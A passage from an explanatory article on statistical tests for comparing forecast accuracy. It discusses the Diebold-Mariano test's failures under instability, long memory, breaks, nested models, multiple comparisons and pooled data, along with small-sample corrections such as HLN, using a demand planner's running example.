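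Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, compared the fluctuation test with the DM test on simulated records of 80 forecasts. When one forecaster's information became much noisier for the last 20 periods, the fluctuation test detected the difference 88 percent of the time and the DM test 55 percent. When a smaller difference lasted throughout the record, the DM test detected it about 92 percent of the time and the fluctuation test about 65 percent. The fluctuation test therefore suits a planner who suspects a lasting change, such as a product reaching maturity or a competitor opening nearby.

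The fluctuation test is less suitable for seasonal differences. In a 48-month record, a window covering 30 percent is 14 months long, so a system's winter gains and summer losses largely cancel within each window. Shorter windows would separate them, but Giacomini and Rossi found that with very short windows the test rejects too often when the forecasts are equally accurate. A planner who knows when the seasons fall can use the regression form of the DM test with a seasonal indicator to estimate the advantage in each season.

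### A few extreme months

A demand shock may last only a month or two, which is too short for either test. Suppose two systems tie in every month except one, when panic buying empties the shelves and the new system's loss is smaller by D. Over T months, the average differential is D/T. The variance of the differentials is (D²/T)(1 − 1/T), so without autocovariances

DM = (D/T) / √((D²/T²)(1 − 1/T)) = 1/√(1 − 1/T).

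D cancels out of the statistic. In a 48-month record, the statistic is 1.01 whether the new system's advantage in that month was 10 units or 10 million, because the shock raises the standard error in proportion to the average. Iacone and colleagues prove more generally that as a single extreme differential grows relative to the rest of the record, the absolute value of the DM statistic approaches one.

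The pandemic provided a real example, in a comparison of the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP with a naive forecast of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's root mean squared error was 0.37 percentage points and the naive forecast's was 1.66, and the DM statistic was −7.27 in the survey's favour. In the first three quarters of 2020, the survey tracked the collapse and rebound well and the naive forecast missed them. Adding those quarters reduced the survey's error from 22 to 16 percent of the naive forecast's. But the DM statistic shrank to −1.92, smaller in magnitude than the 2.03 needed for significance, and the fluctuation test's result was no longer significant either.

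Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving a brief, extreme episode out of the main test and examining it separately. If its date is known, their S test, adapted from earlier work by Donald Andrews, compares the differential's squared deviation during the episode with those in normal periods. If the date is unknown, the MAX procedure checks whether the largest squared differential in a recent monitoring window exceeds the largest earlier in the record. When nothing has changed, each period is about equally likely to contain the largest value, so monitoring the last 4 of 80 periods gives a false-rejection rate of 5 percent. In simulations where one forecaster's noise variance rose eightfold only in the final period, the S test detected the change 67 percent of the time, the MAX procedure 61 percent and the DM test 3 percent.

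Both procedures square the differentials, so the user still has to check the sign of the unsquared values to see which forecast did better. For a company that loses most of its money in shortages, the excluded month may matter more to the choice of system than the other 47.

### Long memory

Some series have long memory, meaning that their autocorrelation is never very strong but fades extremely slowly. Their autocovariances shrink roughly in proportion to j^(2d−1) at lag j, where the memory parameter d lies between 0 and 0.5. Such a series is covariance stationary, so it meets Diebold's assumption as he states it, but its autocovariances add up to infinity. The variance of its average over T observations falls in proportion to T^(2d−1) instead of 1/T. If d is 0.4, halving that variance requires a record 32 times as long.

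Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, show how long memory can pass from the outcome to the loss differential. With squared error, the differential contains the term −2(μ₁ − μ₂)yₜ, where yₜ is the outcome and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two forecasts. If the averages differ, the outcome's long memory enters the differential unless the forecasts' own movements cancel it. Unbiased forecasts reduce the problem but do not always remove it.

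In their simulations with 50 observations and d at 0.4, the standard test falsely rejected equal accuracy about 65 percent of the time, and fixed-smoothing critical values only reduced this to about 40 percent. As the number of observations grows, the standard test's false-rejection rate approaches 100 percent.

They then re-examined whether the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility implied by option prices, improves forecasts of the S&P 500's volatility over the next month. Adding the VIX to a simple model lowered the mean squared error from 0.292 to 0.269 over 3,883 daily forecasts. The standard DM statistic was 2.97, well above the one-sided threshold of 1.645. Versions that estimate the memory parameter and adjust the standard error for it gave statistics between 0.93 and 1.19, below the threshold. Treating sudden price jumps separately in the model still significantly improved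 forecasts one and five days ahead with these adjusted tests.

A retailer with ten years of daily sales could use these adjusted tests if shocks to demand fade very slowly. Coroneo and Iacone note that the approach is unsuited to records of moderate length, so a planner with four years of monthly forecasts could not use it.

### Breaks that inflate the standard error

A break in the average differential can look like long memory while causing the opposite error. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021) explain why in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*. Suppose that the expected differential is μ₁ for a share p of a long record and μ₂ for the rest. The usual formula measures every deviation from the overall average, which is wrong for both parts. This adds approximately

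p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

to every autocovariance, including those at lags where the true value is zero. The autocorrelations seem to fade very slowly, the estimated long-run variance is too large, and the DM statistic is too small. Each additional lag brings in another copy of the same error.

The table shows the effect in the planner's comparison of the new system with the current one. In every case, the random variation has a standard deviation of 5 units and no autocorrelation, and only the pattern of the new system's advantage over the 48 months differs.

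| New system's expected advantage | Average advantage | DM, no autocovariances | DM, three Bartlett-weighted lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units every month | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 units for half of each year, −4 for the other half | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 units, plus 60 during one six-month promotion | 9.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 units, plus 200 in one month of extreme demand | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The seasonal pattern repeats every year, so it adds no uncertainty to an average over complete years, but the formula counts it as random variation. The promotion makes the new system's average advantage almost five times as large, yet with three lags the result is no longer significant.

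Casini and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated the DM test. One forecast relied on a predictor that became useless for 21 of about 200 periods and shifted further and further from its normal level. As the shift grew, that forecast became worse, but the power of the usual versions of the test eventually fell towards zero. Casini's earlier double-kernel estimator calculates autocovariances within short stretches of the record and averages them, so a break affects only the stretches around it. The test kept its power with this estimator, though in theory its rejection rate when the forecasts are equally accurate can be less precise than with the standard estimator.

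When autocorrelations fade slowly, including more lags reduces false rejections if the persistence is real, but makes a real difference harder to detect if the persistence comes from a break. It may not be possible to tell which is the case from the statistics alone in a short record, but a company usually knows when it ran a promotion, changed its prices or lost a major customer. In the promotion example, adding an indicator for the six promotional months to the regression removes the break. The estimated advantage in the other 42 months is then 2 units, with a DM statistic of about 2.6.

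## Comparing forecasting models, and comparing many at once

Many researchers use the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models, although Diebold and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts. They fit two models to the early part of a historical record, forecast the next period as if its outcome were still unknown, then move forward one period and repeat. They can estimate each model's parameters once (a fixed window), or re-estimate them at each step from the latest R periods (a rolling window) or from all the data so far (an expanding window).

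A model's parameters are estimated with error, so "more accurate" can mean two things. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) divides the tests into two groups according to which meaning they use. The first group began with work by Kenneth West in 1996 and compares the errors that the models would make with the best possible parameter values. The second began with *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) and compares the errors that the models make with their estimated parameters.

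Suppose monthly demand for a product varies randomly around a stable average, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. One forecast is always the budget figure, 100 tonnes. The other is average demand over the previous 25 months. Forecasting with the true average would give a mean squared error of 100, and estimating that average from 25 months of data adds 100/25, or 4.

| True average demand | Budget figure's mean squared error | Averaging model's, with the true average | Averaging model's, with a 25-month estimate |
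|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| 101 | 101 | 100 | 104 |
| 102 | 104 | 100 | 104 |
| 104 | 116 | 100 | 104 |

When the true average is 100, the two models are equally good, but the 25-month average gives worse forecasts. At 101, averaging is the better model but still gives worse forecasts. At 102, averaging is the better model and the forecasts are equally accurate. A planner has to work with estimated parameters, so the last column is the relevant one. An economist studying whether unemployment helps to predict inflation at all may care more about the third column.

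### Why nested models break the normal approximation

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. For example, the budget forecast is the averaging model with its parameter set to 100. Researchers compare nested models whenever they add a predictor to an existing model, because the old model is the new one with the predictor's coefficient set to zero.

If the extra parameter is useless, both models make the same errors when their parameters have the best possible values. The loss differential is then zero in every period, so its variance is also zero and the DM statistic is zero divided by zero.

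Estimation error keeps the two sets of forecasts apart in practice. Let the true average be 100, let a be the amount by which the estimated average exceeds it, and let ε be the month's surprise. The budget forecast's error is ε and the other forecast's is ε − a, so the loss differential is

d = ε² − (ε − a)² = 2aε − a².

As the estimation sample grows, a shrinks towards zero, and both the average differential and its standard error shrink with it, so their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. The term −a² also pulls the average below zero, in favour of the smaller model. In the example, the expected differential is −4 and the standard deviation is about 40, so with 48 forecasts the DM statistic would centre near −0.7 instead of zero. The usual thresholds would then make it too hard to find that an extra predictor helps.

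Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation can make this worse. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, show that if the number of lags grows with the length of the record, the test statistic's numerator shrinks faster than its denominator. The statistic then converges to zero, and the test almost never rejects.

### Three corrections for estimated parameters

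West's 1996 method, for models that are not nested, adds the uncertainty from parameter estimation to the standard error so that the statistic is approximately normal. This correction is often zero. As Corradi and colleagues explain, it vanishes in large samples if the researcher fits and compares the models with the same loss function, such as least squares followed by squared error. This is because the best parameters minimise the expected loss, and near the minimum a small parameter error hardly changes that loss. The correction also vanishes if there are few forecasts relative to the data used for estimation. It matters most when a planner fits models by least squares and then compares them with an asymmetric stock cost.

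In 2001, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the distributions that replace the normal one when models are nested. The critical values depend on the number of extra parameters, the ratio of forecasts to estimation periods, and the type of estimation window. Their results suit a researcher who wants to know whether a predictor has any value and who controls the whole forecasting exercise.

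Clark and West offered a simpler adjustment in 2007. They add the squared gap between the two forecasts to each loss differential:

adjusted d = e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²,

where f₁ and e₁ are the smaller model's forecast and error, and f₂ and e₂ are the larger model's. In the example the gap is a, so the adjustment cancels −a² and leaves 2aε, which averages zero when the extra parameter is useless. The user then runs a one-sided test on the adjusted series with normal critical values, which are approximately right.

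This adjustment can mislead someone choosing a forecast. When true average demand is 101 tonnes, the 25-month average has a mean squared error 3 units higher than the budget figure's. The squared gap between the forecasts averages 5, so the adjusted differential averages +2. With enough data, the Clark-West test would correctly show that the larger model is better, even though its forecasts would still be worse than the budget figure.

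### Testing the method as used

Giacomini and White proposed testing the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the fitting procedure and the length of the estimation window. If a company will always re-estimate its model from the latest 25 months, estimation error is part of the method's performance, so there is no reason to remove it from the comparison.

Their theory assumes that the estimation window stays limited while the number of forecasts grows. Estimation error then never disappears, so even nested models still make different forecasts and the variance of the loss differential stays above zero. Forecasters can again use the ordinary DM statistic with normal critical values if the loss differentials meet the usual conditions on their behaviour over time.

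An expanding window does not fit this theory, because the estimates keep improving and this changes the expected loss, but many researchers use one. Discussion slides on McCracken's later work, also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, include a survey of 50 articles from a year of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Of the twenty articles that reported DM-type statistics, eleven used expanding windows, eight used rolling windows and one used a fixed window.

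### McCracken's counterexample

Giacomini and White also allowed fixed windows. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the two methods are equally accurate but the statistic grows without limit. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019) works through the algebra for a case much like the one in the table.

Suppose that the planner estimates the average once, from the first 25 months, and that the true average is 102 tonnes, so the two methods have the same expected squared error. An estimate of 101 has a mean squared error of 101 from then on, compared with 104 for the budget figure, a lasting advantage of 3. An estimate of 105 has a lasting disadvantage of 5. These differences average zero over all the estimates the planner might have obtained, but the planner has only one. With the estimate of 101, the differentials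 have a standard deviation of 20, so the DM statistic will be around 1.0 after 48 months and 5.2 after 1,200.

The differentials in this example are covariance stationary. The correlation between any two months is about 0.01, too small to notice in a plot, but it does not shrink as the months get further apart. McCracken uses this example to argue against Diebold's claim that covariance stationarity is enough for the DM statistic to be approximately normal. The objection is correct, because these differentials are not weakly dependent.

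The rejection is wrong only if it is taken as a judgment on the method of averaging 25 months. A forecast of 101 is more accurate than a forecast of 100 when average demand is 102, so a planner choosing between those two numbers would get the right answer. The slides' count also suggests that few published comparisons use a fixed window.

Rolling windows avoid the problem, but they are likely to cause long-lasting autocorrelation. Each month's estimate shares most of its data with the next, so with a 25-month window the differentials can be correlated for up to 24 months, even for forecasts made one month ahead. The h − 1 rule would include none of these lags. In McCracken's simulations of one-step forecasts with rolling windows, a test at the 5 percent level falsely rejected between 3 and 7 percent of the time in most cases, and up to 9 percent with only 25 forecasts. At longer horizons,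 the rate reached 20 percent.

Skewed outcomes can cause larger errors. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, simulated 100 forecasts of a strongly skewed outcome with a three-period rolling window. The DM test with Newey-West standard errors falsely rejected equal accuracy 20 percent of the time. A test that compares the average differentials in the two halves of the record rejected 6 percent of the time. But that test has little power because, with only two averages, its statistic must exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

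### Equal accuracy in every situation

Giacomini and White's conditional test has a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known when the forecasts are made can predict which will have the smaller loss. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes it as a regression of each day's loss differential on a constant and earlier differentials. A significant coefficient might show that a system which did well yesterday will probably do well today.

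Zhu and Timmermann showed how demanding this hypothesis is. With squared error, the loss differential is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂).

If the forecasts differ, its expected value is zero only when the expected outcome is halfway between them. If one system forecasts 40 units and another 50, expected demand must be 45, and it must be midway between the two forecasts every month. They proved that this is impossible for rolling-window forecasts of many common types of series, in which the expected outcome depends on data older than the window.

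McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed artificial cases in which the hypothesis holds, but found them "strange and very unlikely to ever exist in economic data". In his example of three banks forecasting inflation, expected inflation cannot always be halfway between the first and second banks' forecasts and also halfway between the first and third banks' forecasts, unless the second and third banks' forecasts are identical. He also found that the test often failed to detect departures from the hypothesis, with power rarely above 70 percent even with 1,000 forecasts.

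A planner therefore learns little from failing to reject this hypothesis, since it is almost certainly false. The regression can still help the planner choose a forecast, which was part of Giacomini and White's aim. If last month's differential predicts this month's, the planner can switch between systems and check on later data whether switching helps.

### Full-sample comparison and its critics

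Diebold thinks that researchers who have the models themselves should usually not compare them by holding back part of the record and testing forecasts of it. Holding data back leaves less for estimation, while the best-established methods of model comparison use every observation. For two nested linear models with normal errors, the classical F test on the full sample is the most powerful test available. Bayesian comparison, which weighs models by how probable they make the observed data, also uses the full sample.

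The usual worry about full-sample comparison is overfitting, in which a model with many parameters fits past accidents that will not recur. Diebold answers that information criteria already penalise this. For a linear regression with k parameters and T observations, two common criteria are equivalent to

AIC = e^(2k/T) × MSE and SIC = T^(k/T) × MSE,

where MSE is the mean squared error over the data used to fit the model. The user chooses the model with the smallest value. With 60 months of data, one more predictor has to reduce the mean squared error by at least 3.3 percent to improve the AIC and 6.6 percent to improve the SIC.

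Diebold still thinks simulated forecasts are useful for studying when one model does better than another, such as during recessions. He adds that such comparisons should use the figures available at the time rather than later revisions, though researchers rarely do this.

In their 2015 reply, *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann defended out-of-sample tests as a safeguard against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the best. A model with k useless predictors always fits the data used to estimate it better than the true model does, lowering the sum of squared errors by k error variances on average. On new data it does worse by the same average amount. The AIC's penalty corrects for the resulting gap of 2k error variances.

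They then calculated how much searching it takes to produce a false success. A single model with four useless predictors, chosen in advance, had a 5 percent chance of beating the true model in-sample by a set margin. To have the same chance out of sample, a researcher had to try all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20 predictors. A large model's out-of-sample success is therefore harder to explain as the result of a search than an in-sample success.

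Hansen and Timmermann note that this protection exists because estimation error handicaps larger models, so it weakens if the researcher removes that handicap with the Clark-West adjustment. Searching over the date at which the forecasts begin can also raise a 5 percent false-rejection rate to more than 20 percent. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

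The dispute matters to a company mainly when its own analysts build models. Full-sample methods need a likelihood or a list of parameters, and the company won't have either for forecasts from closed software or expert judgment.

### Models that may overlap

Two models can reduce to the same model without being nested. Suppose both predict demand from last year's sales, but one adds the weather and the other adds web searches. If neither addition helps, the best version of each model uses only last year's sales. Corradi and colleagues call such models overlapping. The analyst doesn't know in advance whether the additions help, and so doesn't know whether the normal approximation applies.

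Their solution is to add random noise to the DM statistic. For P forecasts, they draw P random numbers zₜ from a standard normal distribution and compute

(√P × d̄ + η × Σzₜ/√P) / √(ω̂² + η² × Σzₜ²/P).

The multiplier η shrinks as the record grows. When the models differ, the noise becomes negligible and the result approaches the ordinary DM statistic. When they overlap, the original numerator and denominator shrink faster than η, so the noise dominates and the result approaches a standard normal distribution. The analyst chooses η from the data, balancing the loss of power against the risk of false rejections.

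The drawback is that the result depends on the random numbers drawn when the models overlap. If 100 analysts tested the same data with different random numbers, about five would reject equal accuracy. Corradi and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sets of random numbers and rejecting equal accuracy only if every repetition leads to rejection. With three sets, the false-rejection rate for overlapping models falls to about 0.01 percent, but the test becomes less able to detect small differences.

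This method requires access to the models, because the choice of η depends on how they were fitted. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) develops a test for comparing forecasters who don't disclose their methods. Like the fluctuation test, it uses the largest average differential in a moving window, but the window's share of the record shrinks as the record grows. This makes estimation error negligible within each window, so the test can compare the underlying models from the forecasts alone. In an application to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the professionals beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in short recessions.

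### Testing many forecasts against a benchmark

A planner who compares 20 candidate systems with the current one will probably find a significant difference even if all of them are equally accurate. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 percent false-rejection rate, the probability of at least one false rejection is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which corresponds to a DM statistic beyond about ±3.02. This guards against false positives but can be too strict, because tests against the same benchmark are usually correlated. If the current system's forecasts were unusually accurate one year by chance, all 20 candidates will look bad together.

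Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, takes this correlation into account. Its null hypothesis is that no candidate has a smaller expected loss than the benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each candidate's average advantage over the benchmark and record the largest.
2. Build an artificial record by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random from the real one, keeping all the candidates' results for a month together.
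3. Subtract each candidate's original average from its average in the artificial record, so that the null hypothesis holds, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that are at least as large as the real one.

The blocks preserve autocorrelation, and keeping each month's results together preserves the correlation between candidates. If 20 candidates had independent, normally distributed DM statistics, the largest would have to exceed about 2.80 to be significant at the 5 percent level, compared with 1.645 for one candidate chosen in advance. This threshold falls as the candidates become more alike.

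Very poor candidates can weaken the reality check, because their erratic results raise the threshold for the other candidates. In 2005, Peter Hansen reduced this problem by dividing each average by its standard error and limiting the influence of candidates that are clearly worse than the benchmark. In the same year, Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended the approach to identify every candidate that beats the benchmark, not just establish that one does. Corradi and colleagues' noise method also has a version for these comparisons.

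### Finding the best without a benchmark

A company choosing among seven new systems may have no natural benchmark. It could run 21 pairwise tests, but the results might not give a clear ranking. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, lists the systems that could plausibly be the best. The analyst first tests whether all seven are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the system with the worst standardised loss and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. With a long record, a 90 percent set contains the best system at least 90 percent of the time.

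The size of the set depends on how informative the data are. With twelve noisy months of data, all seven systems might stay in the set even if some are better than others. If three remain, the company can choose among them on price or ease of use, though the cheapest may still be less accurate than the best.

The "multiple comparisons with the best" test uses ranks instead of average losses, which suits a company with many products measured in different units. For each product, the analyst ranks the methods from most to least accurate, then averages each method's ranks over all the products. With K methods and N products, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

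q × √(K(K + 1)/(12N)),

where q comes from the distribution of the range of K independent standard normal variables. With five methods and 200 products, q is 3.86 at the 5 percent level and the required distance is 0.43. A method with an average rank of 2.6 would then be significantly better than one with 3.1, but not significantly better than one with 3.0. Alex Koning, Philip Hans Franses, Michèle Hibon and Herman Stekler applied the test in 2005 to the M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 3,003 series, and later researchers have used it on inventory results.

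Ranks prevent a few high-volume products from dominating the result, but they don't reflect the size of each difference. A method could win narrowly on 150 products, lose badly on the 50 most expensive, and still have the better average rank. The formula also treats the products as independent. If a heatwave raises demand for 80 drinks at once, a method that forecasts well in hot weather may win on all 80 for the same reason, but the test will count these as 80 separate wins.

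### Pooling products and horizons

The same mistake can make a DM test look far more conclusive than it is. A planner with 200 products and 12 months of forecasts has 2,400 loss differentials, and it is tempting to put them all into one test as if they were independent. But products share holidays, weather and economic conditions. If n products' differentials have equal variance σ² and any two have a correlation of r in the same month, the variance of their average for that month is

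(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 200 products and a correlation of only 0.1, the correct variance is 20.9 times the one that assumes independence. The correct standard error is therefore about 4.6 times as large, and a reported DM statistic of 6 should be about 1.3.

*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (Tshisikhawe, Sigauke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk. It compared two models of South African wind speeds at 19 weather stations, using forecasts made on five dates for one to ten days ahead. The new model's root mean squared error was 17.4 percent lower. When each horizon was tested separately, the DM statistics ranged from 0.99 to 3.40, and the difference was significant at only four of the ten horizons. The pooled test over all stations and horizons gave a statistic of 6.44.

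The researchers do not explain how they calculated the pooled standard error, but the size of the statistic suggests that they assumed the forecast horizons were independent. If they were, the right way to combine the ten separate statistics would be to add them and divide by √10, which gives 6.38. If the statistics were perfectly correlated, the combined statistic would be their average, 2.02. The correct value is probably between these two, since the same weather systems affect successive days. The separate tests may also overstate the evidence, because their p-values match a calculation that treats the 19 stations as independent, although the study found spatial correlation over a range of about 103 kilometres.

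The repair is to average the loss differentials across products within each period before testing:

Dₜ = (1/n) Σ dᵢₜ, summed over products i = 1, …, n.

The planner then runs an ordinary DM test on the T values of Dₜ. With 200 products and 12 months, the test has 12 observations instead of 2,400. If the products' differentials rise and fall together, Dₜ will vary more from month to month, and the standard error will reflect this without the planner having to estimate thousands of correlations. The standard error still needs the usual correction for autocorrelation between months. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* describes a test of this kind that uses one loss differential for each day's 24 hourly price forecasts.

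The planner can treat horizons similarly by averaging the differentials of all forecasts issued on the same date. In the wind study, this would leave five averages, one for each date. The dates are hundreds of days apart, so the averages may be close to independent. However, with only five observations, a t-test statistic must exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5 percent level. When a company issues forecasts every month for the next six months, successive averages overlap, and the standard error should allow for at least five lags.

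Before averaging, the planner has to decide how much each product should count. Adding squared errors in units lets the products with the largest sales volumes dominate, while dividing each product's loss by its typical size gives a box of screws the same influence as a turbine. Weighting by the cost of a forecast error is usually closer to what the company cares about. A single average can also hide, for example, that a new system improves forecasts for 150 products and worsens them for 50. Testing each product separately to find those 50 brings back the multiple-testing problem, with 200 tests.

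## False rejections in small samples and the corrections for them

A planner who averages 200 products into one monthly series has only one observation per month, often 12 to 48 in total. With so few observations, the original DM test tends to reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy too often when it is true. The false-rejection rate can be 10 or 15 percent instead of the intended 5 percent, so a planner may pay for a new system that is no more accurate than the old one.

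### Why short records cause false rejections

False rejections in small samples occur mostly because the test underestimates the long-run variance, on average, when it estimates it from the same few differentials as the average. The formula measures deviations from the sample average instead of the unknown true mean, and these deviations are too small because the differentials lie closer to their own average. For independent months and one-step forecasts, the expected estimate is (T − 1)/T times the true variance, so with 12 months it is 8 percent too low. Each autocovariance in the formula adds a similar shortfall.

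The estimate of the standard error is also noisy, and noise raises the rate of false rejections even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose the true standard error is 1 and the estimate is 0.7 half of the time and 1.3 the other half. With a threshold of 1.96, the test falsely rejects 17 percent of the time when the estimate is 0.7 and 1 percent of the time when it is 1.3, or 9 percent overall. The threshold would give 5 percent only if the standard error were known exactly.

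Even in the easiest case, with independent, normally distributed differentials and one-step forecasts, the original test falsely rejects 10.9 percent of the time with 8 forecasts, 8.7 percent with 12 and 5.8 percent with 48.

### False-rejection rates in simulations

Researchers measure false-rejection rates in harder cases by generating thousands of artificial records in which two forecasts are equally accurate, testing each record and counting the rejections. Diebold and Mariano (1995), Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), and Todd Clark (1999) all used much the same design. Each forecast error is a weighted sum of the latest random shock and the h − 1 shocks before it, so errors fewer than h periods apart share shocks, as they would for optimal h-step forecasts.

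According to Triacca's lecture slides, *Lesson19*, Diebold and Mariano's own experiments showed that the test rejects too often, by an amount that depends on the autocorrelation of the errors and the length of the record. Clark found that Bartlett weights could make the over-rejection worse. Harvey and colleagues point out that both studies looked no further than two steps ahead, and the over-rejection grows with the forecast horizon.

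Shin and Schor covered longer horizons. In their main design, one forecast is always zero and the other is the average outcome over a rolling window. They set the true mean so that both forecasts have the same expected squared error. The table gives false-rejection rates for 75 forecasts, averaged over windows of 25 to 175 periods. A reliable test would reject 5 percent of the time.

| Version of the test | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
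|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal critical values | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| HLN correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett weights on 3 lags, normal critical values | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Bartlett weights on 11 lags, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Bartlett weights on 11 lags, fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

With 75 monthly forecasts, which take more than six years to collect, the original Diebold-Mariano test still falsely rejects equal accuracy three times as often as it should for forecasts made a year ahead. With 1,000 forecasts, its false rejection rate is 4 percent or lower at all three horizons.

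### The HLN correction

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) proposed the most common correction in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. They multiply the DM statistic by a factor that offsets the bias, then compare the result with Student's t distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal distribution's and so allow for some of the noise.

The factor comes from comparing the expected value of the variance estimate with the value it should have. Let V be the true variance of the average differential. A record of T periods has T − j pairs of periods that are j apart, so if autocovariances beyond lag h − 1 are zero,

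V = (1/T)[γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/T)γⱼ], summed over j = 1, …, h − 1.

Using the sample average instead of the true mean lowers the expected product of two deviations by approximately V. The sample autocovariance adds up T − j such products and divides by T, so its expected value is approximately

E(γ̂ⱼ) ≈ (1 − j/T)(γⱼ − V).

Substituting this into the original estimator, γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁), gives

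E(ω̂²) ≈ TV − V[1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/T)] = V[T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T].

The estimate should equal TV. Dividing the expected value by TV gives the proportion that the estimator captures on average, and the square root of that proportion corrects the statistic:

HLN = DM × √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T].

For one-step forecasts, the factor is √((T − 1)/T), and the corrected test is the ordinary t-test of whether the mean differential is zero. The factor is zero when h equals T, which is appropriate because the estimator would then sum the autocovariances at every available lag, and that sum is exactly zero.

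In the twelve-month example with two-month-ahead forecasts, the proportion is (12 + 1 − 4 + 2/12)/12, or 0.764. Its square root is 0.874, which lowers the DM statistic from 2.12 to 1.86. The 5 percent critical value of Student's t with T − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom is 2.20, so the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. The p-value rises from 0.034 to about 0.09. Rescaling the statistic causes roughly half of that increase, and the t distribution causes the rest.

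The HLN correction removes the average bias in the variance estimate but accounts for only part of its noise. Student's t with T − 1 degrees of freedom describes the uncertainty in an ordinary variance, but a twelve-month horizon also requires estimates of eleven autocovariances, each with its own error. This helps to explain why the HLN version does well at short horizons in Shin and Schor's simulations but still falsely rejects 10.8 percent of the time at h = 12.

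### When the variance estimate is negative

The HLN correction cannot help when the estimated long-run variance is negative, because the test statistic then cannot be computed. Diebold and Mariano expected this to be rare. Clark found it in less than 3 percent of his simulated data sets and excluded them, but he too looked only at short horizons.

Harvey and colleagues measured how often false rejections occur with longer horizons and short records, using 10,000 artificial records for each case. The table shows the results for errors with no autocorrelation.

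| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 7% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| h = 4 | 28% | 12% | 3% | 0.2% |
| h = 6 | 42% | 22% | 9% | 2% |

Autocorrelation in the errors lowers these rates somewhat. At h = 6 with 16 forecasts, the rate is 19 percent with moderate autocorrelation and 12 percent with strong autocorrelation.

The HLN formula helps explain the pattern. With 8 forecasts and a horizon of 6, the variance estimate averages only about 9 percent of the true variance, so a little noise can push it below zero. With 64 forecasts at the same horizon, it averages 84 percent.

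Some published comparisons use few enough forecasts, relative to the horizon, to risk a negative variance estimate. Harvey and colleagues cite four that used horizons of six or more with fewer than 25 forecasts, and two others, with 18 and 24 forecasts, that reported negative estimates. In their simulations, modelled on a real study of euro-area inflation, negative estimates were very rare for 29 forecasts made four quarters ahead. They occurred about 15 percent of the time for 25 forecasts made eight quarters ahead and 33 percent of the time for 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead.

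Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test automatically rejects equal accuracy. The analyst could instead decline to reject, or fall back on the ordinary variance or on Bartlett weights. Another option is to use an estimator that cannot go negative, and to use it for every record. Harvey and colleagues compared these remedies, and the table gives their results for 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, where a reliable test would falsely reject 10 percent of the time.

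| Remedy | False rejections, moderate autocorrelation | False rejections, strong autocorrelation | Power, moderate autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLN, negative estimate counts as a rejection | 32% | 28% | not given |
| HLN, negative estimate counts as no rejection | 13% | 16% | 39% |
| HLN, ordinary variance if negative | 16% | 21% | 47% |
| HLN, Bartlett weights if negative | 20% | 22% | 43% |
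| Bartlett weights on every record | 25% | 31% | 59% |
| Slowest cycles on every record, fixed-smoothing critical values | 11% | 12% | 55% |

For the power column, one forecast's errors had seven times the variance of the other's, and the researchers adjusted each test's threshold so that it falsely rejected exactly 10 percent of the time. A planner can't make that adjustment with real data, so the high power of Bartlett weights is little use in practice. Automatic rejection is the worst choice because it counts a failure of the estimator as evidence that the forecasts differ.

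Harvey and colleagues prefer the method in the last row. They suggest that analysts who keep using the HLN test not reject when the estimate is negative. The rankings barely changed with heavier-tailed errors or with forecasts from estimated models.

### Fixed-smoothing critical values

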